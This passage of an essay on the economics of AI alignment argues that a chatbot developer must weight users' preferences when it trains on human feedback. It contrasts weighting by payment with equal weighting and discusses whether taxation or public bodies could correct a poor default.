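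The three conditions are hard to meet, so this is a good argument for some intervention in markets. But the planner in the model is a government that also sets the income tax, so it doesn't follow that a company should choose its own income weights. Apart from free accounts and cheap plans, the objection seems right for things people buy for themselves.

For shared settings the objection is much weaker, because the developer can't avoid weighting people's preferences. Halpern (2026) explains in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training on human feedback compresses many people's preferences into a single score for each output. A developer that follows revenue has chosen to weight people by payment. It could instead weight them equally, which doesn't require judging what a dollar is worth to anyone. Taxes are also no more likely to make up for a bad default than for a city's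 poor choice of where to build parks. A town council could set a default itself and have the company carry it out, but no such body exists for most of the defaults in a general-purpose chatbot.
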